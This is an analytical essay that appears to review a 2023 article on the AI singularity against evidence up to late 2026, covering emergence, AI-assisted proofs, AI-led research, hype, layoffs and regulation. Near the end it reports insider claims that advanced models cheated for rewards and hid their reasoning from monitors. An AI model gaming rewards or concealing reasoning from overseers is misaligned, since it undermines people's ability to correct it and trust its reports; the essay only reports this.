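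### Emergence in 2025 and 2026

Later research found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. This answers the objection that the jumps come from scoring, although results from small models may not apply to large ones.

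Some of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found that researchers use the word both for sudden jumps in test scores and for any skill that nobody trained a model to have. A model could easily gain such a skill without a sudden jump in its scores. They also describe a rival view, that larger models gradually get better at one thing, learning from examples in the prompt, and that this explains many apparently new skills.

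The dispute was still open in 2026. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with real jumps, but from too few models to settle the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the suddenness of the jumps as contested. The Stanford paper's explanation has held up for many reported jumps but seems unlikely to account for all of them.

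### Donoho's rival explanation

Four months after the article appeared, the Stanford statistician David Donoho accepted that progress had become much faster but denied that a singularity explained it. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credited three habits that machine-learning researchers had adopted more fully than anyone else: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on public leaderboards for the best score on the same task. These habits let a researcher rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and publish the improvement for the next team to use.

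Donoho argued that particular inventions mattered less than people thought. If deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had not taken off in 2012, he thought the same habits and a similar investment would have improved some other method. His evidence is that competitions had already brought computers using older techniques from poor to human-level performance at recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices. This supports his view of the habits, but those tasks were much narrower than holding a conversation about anything.

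Donoho's account also fits poorly with the companies Streitfeld was writing about. OpenAI kept GPT-4's data and design secret, which should have slowed progress if open sharing was the main cause. Donoho could reply that OpenAI built on years of published research and that its own staff could still share everything with one another. He also reports that the world's computing capacity had grown about 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, which alone could explain much of the progress.

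Even if he is right about the cause, it doesn't follow that progress will stop short of superintelligence. His argument may even support the opposite conclusion, because if a script can fetch the data, run the code and read off the score, an AI system can do a good part of the research too.

### Mathematics in 2026

In 2023 Bubeck had said that proving theorems people did not know how to prove would remove all doubt. He wondered what would happen if a future model proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and no human could understand the proof. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use it to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

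Something very close to this happened on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs, but they will need months to work out what ideas it contains. They are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

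The proof came at the end of six months of rapid progress. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carried a million-dollar prize, as the Riemann hypothesis did. In October it released 706 significant results at once. The speed surprised people who knew the field well. In August Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* still described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

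In mathematics, then, Kaplan's weaker claim has come true and Bubeck's condition has been met. The implications for other kinds of work are less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams considers that possible but also suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This second possibility is plausible partly because a computer can check a proof but cannot check a wedding plan in the same way, so in mathematics a model can make thousands of attempts and find out which steps are valid.

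### AI research by AI

An intelligence explosion depends on AI research in particular. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

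IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. An obvious weakness is that Claude was grading its own role. If Claude consistently overrated automation, however, the February figure would be inflated too, so the increase since then is better evidence than the 26% itself.

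Neither number measures the speed of research. If Claude takes over the easy quarter of the work and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, research may go only a little faster. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described something like this bottleneck in a lecture that May (*Import AI 458*, 2026). He said that some colleagues no longer wrote code and instead managed Claude's work, and that people often slowed the systems down. He believed an AI able to build its own successor could arrive within two years, though his dated predictions in the same lecture put it in December 2028, two years and seven months away.

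Within weeks, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave two rather different accounts of AI's contribution to its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, a much weaker claim than that AI was building them alone. Both statements could be true, without an intelligence explosion, if AI's help has kept progress going at its usual rate while other sources of improvement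 ran down.

### Declarations that the singularity has begun

By 2026, unlike in 2023, AI executives were using the word "singularity" freely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from 6 August 2026, collected their statements. Sam Altman had said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been claiming the same since January. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

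Axios defined the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Altman and Musk have a reasonable case under that definition, because AI already does some of the work of making better AI. In the same report, Axios noted that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers, so the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement.

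In July or August 2026, soon after Altman's remark, Gary Marcus replied with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and argued that the singularity had not arrived under any of several definitions: people had not merged with computers, they could still switch AI off, they could still see some way into the future, and no machine far surpassed them at every intellectual activity, as I. J. Good's definition requires. Marcus had once listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do no more than two.

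His points about merging and about Good's definition are hard to answer. His point about switching AI off is weaker, because he concedes that greed keeps companies from doing it, so being able to do it gives people little control. His point about seeing the future is also weaker now. He wrote before the Riemann proof, and expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year. Vinge's idea would lead people to expect this kind of surprise, though a bad forecast about mathematics doesn't make the whole future unforeseeable.

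Two positions from November are more moderate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also took the automation of AI research seriously, but did not assume it would end in superintelligence. They argued that people and organizations change slowly and will set the pace of AI's effects. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof, which came ten days later, fits the first category well, since Lean can check every line of it.

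In a debate on 27 November, after the proof, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the debate as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). By Erdil's estimates, Altman is probably wrong that the singularity has begun in Good's sense, but there is still about a 20% chance that it will happen within about two years.

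## The article's argument about religion, profit and regulation

Streitfeld bases his doubts about the singularity on three claims: belief in it imitates religion, talk of it is good for profits, and its first real effect may be job cuts. Each could be true without the others, and all three could be true even if the singularity is coming.

### Belief in the singularity as a religion

In the article, Baldur Bjarnason and Rodney Brooks both make the comparison with religion, Bjarnason by referring to monks in the year 1000 and Brooks by remarking on eternal life without God, but neither gives evidence for it. Brooks had offered some in his 2003 book *Flesh and Machines*. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All*, he recalls a talk that his former postdoctoral student Pattie Maes gave in Linz, Austria, in 1993. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly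 predicted that humans would download their consciousness into silicon. She plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy, and according to Brooks, the years matched for everyone.

Brooks does not say how many people Maes found. Their predictions could also have a cause other than fear of death. AI enthusiasts have often thought success was about thirty years away, and a forty-year-old who thinks so will predict a date around his seventieth birthday whether or not he fears death. Predictions from people of very different ages would help to separate the explanations, because people who fear death should predict a shorter wait the older they are.

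Kurzweil doesn't fit the pattern, because he turned seventy in 2018 and will be 97 in 2045, when he predicts humans will merge with computers. He does fit a looser version that allows any date within the lifetime a forecaster hopes for, since he takes supplements in order to live until then. But that version is very easy to satisfy if the forecaster hopes to live forever.

The scholar of religion Geraci (2010) makes a more careful comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers thought that evil ruled the present world, that God would soon defeat it, and that the faithful would receive glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Geraci finds the same story in the books of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, with evolution in God's role. In their account, people suffer because their bodies make them learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Evolution will rescue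 them by moving their minds into machines, and simulation will bring back the dead. Most of these writers reject the God of the Bible, but Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced early industrial robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Neither idea involves escaping from the body. The contrast suggests that Western hopes for AI come partly from Western religion, though two cultures are a small sample. Geraci also thinks that hostile fiction helps spread those hopes by making them familiar. One of his examples is Charles Stross, the novelist whom Streitfeld quotes against the industry. In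 Stross's fiction, post-singularity machines use uploaded human minds as money.

As for Bjarnason's monks, historians dispute whether anyone panicked in the year 1000. Landes (2000), in *The Fear of an Apocalyptic Year 1000*, traces the dispute to Jules Michelet, who in the 1830s described whole populations waiting for the end. After the Paris Commune of 1871, historians dismissed this as a romantic legend, arguing that most of the documents concerned other years or were later inventions, and that few people at the time knew the date. Landes thinks Michelet was closer to the truth, but that both sides focused too much on fear. People who expect the end soon also feel great hope, and the chronicler Rodulfus Glaber, writing in the 1020s, mentioned both fear and hope.

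This version of the monks is rather like Silicon Valley, since Elon Musk predicted both an age of abundance and a chance of destruction in the same interview. Landes adds that believers respond to a failed date by calculating another. Kurzweil has kept his main dates, 2029 and 2045, for two decades or more. But on ageing he looks more like the believers Landes describes, because when his 2024 deadline for rejuvenation arrived, he was promoting a different breakthrough for 2029.

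None of this shows that the predictions are false. People can want something badly for religious reasons and still be right that it will happen, and Geraci sets aside whether these predictions are accurate. A person's motive matters mainly when they ask to be believed without evidence. Kurzweil's hopes are a good reason to discount his claims about ageing, because his own life is at stake and his record on the subject is poor, but they matter little for his figures on the price of computing, which anyone can check. The comparison with salvation also doesn't fit I. J. Good, who in old age expected human extinction and didn't promise anyone a new body.

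### Whether the talk serves profit

Streitfeld makes his argument about profit mostly by placing facts side by side. He sets Sam Altman's promise of riches beside Altman's signature on the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released in late May 2023. He also reports the market gains of Microsoft and Nvidia shortly after a remark that the people getting rich were mostly rich already.

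Streitfeld does not explain how a warning of extinction would make anyone money. It might advertise the product, because software powerful enough to end the world could presumably handle ordinary office work too. It might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The investor Marc Andreessen accused some chief executives of seeking such rules in 2023, and Fisher and Severini quote his claim that they want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Andreessen invests in AI, so he also had money at stake in the argument.

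The market figures show who gained, but they are weak evidence of why people talked about the singularity. Nvidia's customers were buying its chips, and a shareholder could profit from that without believing in the singularity. Streitfeld has a stronger case about research by companies with a stake in the results, such as Microsoft's research on GPT-4, because outsiders often can't check it.

Streitfeld's account of the extinction statement leaves out the signatories who most weaken the profit explanation. More than 350 people signed, including academics, but besides Altman he mentions only OpenAI staff and computer scientists at Microsoft and Google. One signatory he omits is Geoffrey Hinton, at the time the most cited researcher in computer science. Hinton had left Google that same month because of his fears about AI, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. He has attributed his worry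 to being "mildly depressed", which is neither a commercial motive nor a strong argument. His signature shows that someone could sincerely believe the warning, but it doesn't show that Altman did.

Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the developers' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. A company that issued such warnings only for publicity had taken a considerable risk of being regulated, though one that wanted the cartel Andreessen described would have welcomed regulation.

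On 30 June the Times published Morozov's (2023) *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which took the criticism of the industry further. Morozov argued that the people building AGI do believe in it, and that their belief is the problem. He called this belief "A.G.I.-ism" and considered it a form of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should run as much of society as possible. He said its followers assume that private companies outperform public bodies, that people should adapt to problems instead of removing the causes, and that efficiency matters more than other social goals.

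Uber is Morozov's main example of how this does harm. Investors covered billions of dollars in losses while the company offered cheap rides and courted cities that wanted a substitute for public transport. When investors demanded a return, prices rose, and people who had come to rely on Uber instead of buses were stranded. He expected AI companies to do the same to welfare offices and hospitals, because OpenAI had accepted billions from Microsoft and had considered raising another $100 billion. AGI would not have to exist for people to be harmed, just as Theranos, a start-up that promised to transform blood testing, had victims although its technology was never real.

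Walter Donway, a writer and former foundation officer, defended the industry on the economics website Econlib. He made the fair objection that Morozov judged capitalism by a few recent or merely promised products and ignored the food, transport and medicines that private companies had supplied for generations. Donway also argued that in a free market no company can force its technology on a public institution, but Morozov's argument doesn't depend on force. A city that freely closes its bus routes because private rides are cheap will still struggle to reopen them.

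Donway's best point is that Morozov's real target is capitalism rather than AI. His essay is therefore less useful to Streitfeld than it looks, since Morozov's complaint would apply even if the singularity were real.

Academic work on hype is closer to the article's question. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises a product soon and often ends in disappointment, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilization at some undefined date. Nobody can check such a promise now, so attention and investment can continue for a long time. Deep hype suits venture capitalists because they routinely fund unprofitable companies in the hope of enormous growth later.

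The article's argument explains how AI companies could keep raising money without delivering on their promises, but it doesn't show whether they have delivered. It applies much better to promises of universal abundance than to promises about what the machines can do. Outsiders could check the Turing test results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and both supported the industry's claims.

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their assumptions about history. They also describe how belief in an inevitable AGI reinforces itself, because each company that holds it has a reason to hurry to be first. Sincere belief would have this effect as much as a sales pitch would. Their history includes Henry Adams, a historian who in 1904 derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later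 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams reached something like the idea of the singularity without a commercial motive, though his date also shows the risk of extrapolating from past growth.

By November 2026 there was better evidence about what people inside the companies believed. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be safely released and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. A company cannot sell access to a model it dares not release, so this would be a strange claim to invent for profit. The sources were anonymous, and rumours of overwhelmingly powerful models might still please investors, but these employees were criticizing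 their employers because they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Both companies replied that safety might slow them down, and Anthropic's spokesperson added that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees' complaint partly supports Streitfeld, because they also believe money influences AI companies. But he suspected that money led companies to exaggerate what AI could do, whereas the employees fear that it will lead companies to ignore what AI could do.

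### Job cuts

Streitfeld ends the article by turning Stross's remark about replacing employees with software into a prediction that the singularity might appear "first and foremost" as a way to cut staff. Companies were already attributing layoffs to AI in 2023, which supports "first", but "foremost" is a claim about size rather than timing.

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers regularly lay off more than 1.5 million people in a month (Darling, 2026, *The Tinder-ization of the job market*), so companies blamed AI for roughly one layoff in 300.

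The count could be too low or too high. It leaves out vacancies that companies never fill and teams that shrink as people leave. But a company can cite AI as the reason for layoffs without showing that software now does the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm also tracks layoffs, said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people. A company that dismisses staff to pay for computers has cut jobs because of AI, though not in the way Stross described.

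Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. That 97% drop would be unlikely if software were steadily replacing office workers. It seems more likely to reflect large one-off announcements, or changes in the reasons companies prefer to give for cuts.

Slower hiring may matter more than layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. It had about 31.9 million such jobs. The researchers attributed the shortfall to companies not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million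 jobs.

This could be Stross's prediction coming true quietly, because a company can replace an employee with software when she leaves, without laying her off. But the 1.5 million is the gap between the actual figure and an extrapolated trend, so it can't be used to identify a cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The tech layoffs and rising interest rates of 2022 began before ChatGPT could have replaced anyone.

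Goldman estimated from its modelling that, as of June 2026, AI was eliminating about 11,000 jobs a month, on net, in the affected industries. As a rough check, even if AI had eliminated that many every month since May 2023, the total would be about 460,000, less than a third of the gap.

Evidence about young workers is mixed. Darling discusses a study that found early-career employment in the industries most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. An 8% fall in one group and an 8% rise in the other would produce about the same gap, with no overall loss of jobs. Darling also notes that the fall in employment among recent graduates does not match the timing of AI's spread. Irwin and Brown's figures, however, suggest a link between AI and fewer openings for young workers. Where AI use was widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average,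 while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

Employers are more positive. *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, from the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, presents a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages count employers, not jobs, so a few very large companies could cut more jobs than many small ones add.

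Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Official statistics do not count people as unemployed once they stop looking for work, so the low rate is compatible with weak hiring and doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction. However, these figures don't show that AI drove those people out of the labour force.

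There was also better news in the occupations that AI seems to threaten most. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The overall layoff rate was 1%, close to a historic low. Although openings rose, the hiring rate did not change.

Goldman found that sectors using more AI had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. This is a correlation, and a sector could adopt AI because business was already bad. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the bank's earlier conclusion, from August, that the effects were visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Goldman also estimated that construction work connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend.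 Lichtenberg calls the hardware AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far, though the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

The word "foremost" therefore looks wrong for the first three and a half years, but Goldman expects greater job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. If they do so again, the next recession will test Stross's prediction.

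### Self-regulation and the claim that nobody can stop AI

In the article, Eric Schmidt argues for self-regulation because the industry, unlike the government, can "roughly get it right". His argument relies on the industry's knowledge and ignores that the people who know most about the product also profit from selling it. Their knowledge has not been enough anyway. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, learned to cheat for rewards, and in some cases hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. These are failures by the experts Schmidt wanted to trust, though governments might do no better.

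In May 2023, Altman and his colleagues made a different argument, that stopping AI would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Streitfeld reports their conclusion that others would build it if Silicon Valley did not. The claim about surveillance is plausible if stopping AI means that nobody anywhere ever builds it. It is a much weaker objection to slowing the few leading companies, which governments can find without watching everyone. If every company reasons that the others will go ahead, all of them will, even if each would prefer to wait.

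By late 2026 the companies themselves were discussing limits on AI development. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about pacing the development of the most advanced AI. An agreement among a few companies would not need global surveillance, at least until many others could build equally powerful models.

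The European Union has gone further than voluntary limits. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Officials no longer have to rely on a company's account of its model, but they may still lack the skill to understand what they inspect, which was Schmidt's worry.

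The Commission also has leverage over companies that want European customers, without needing a worldwide surveillance regime. Restricting sales has much less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own use, and Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their future frontier models internal.
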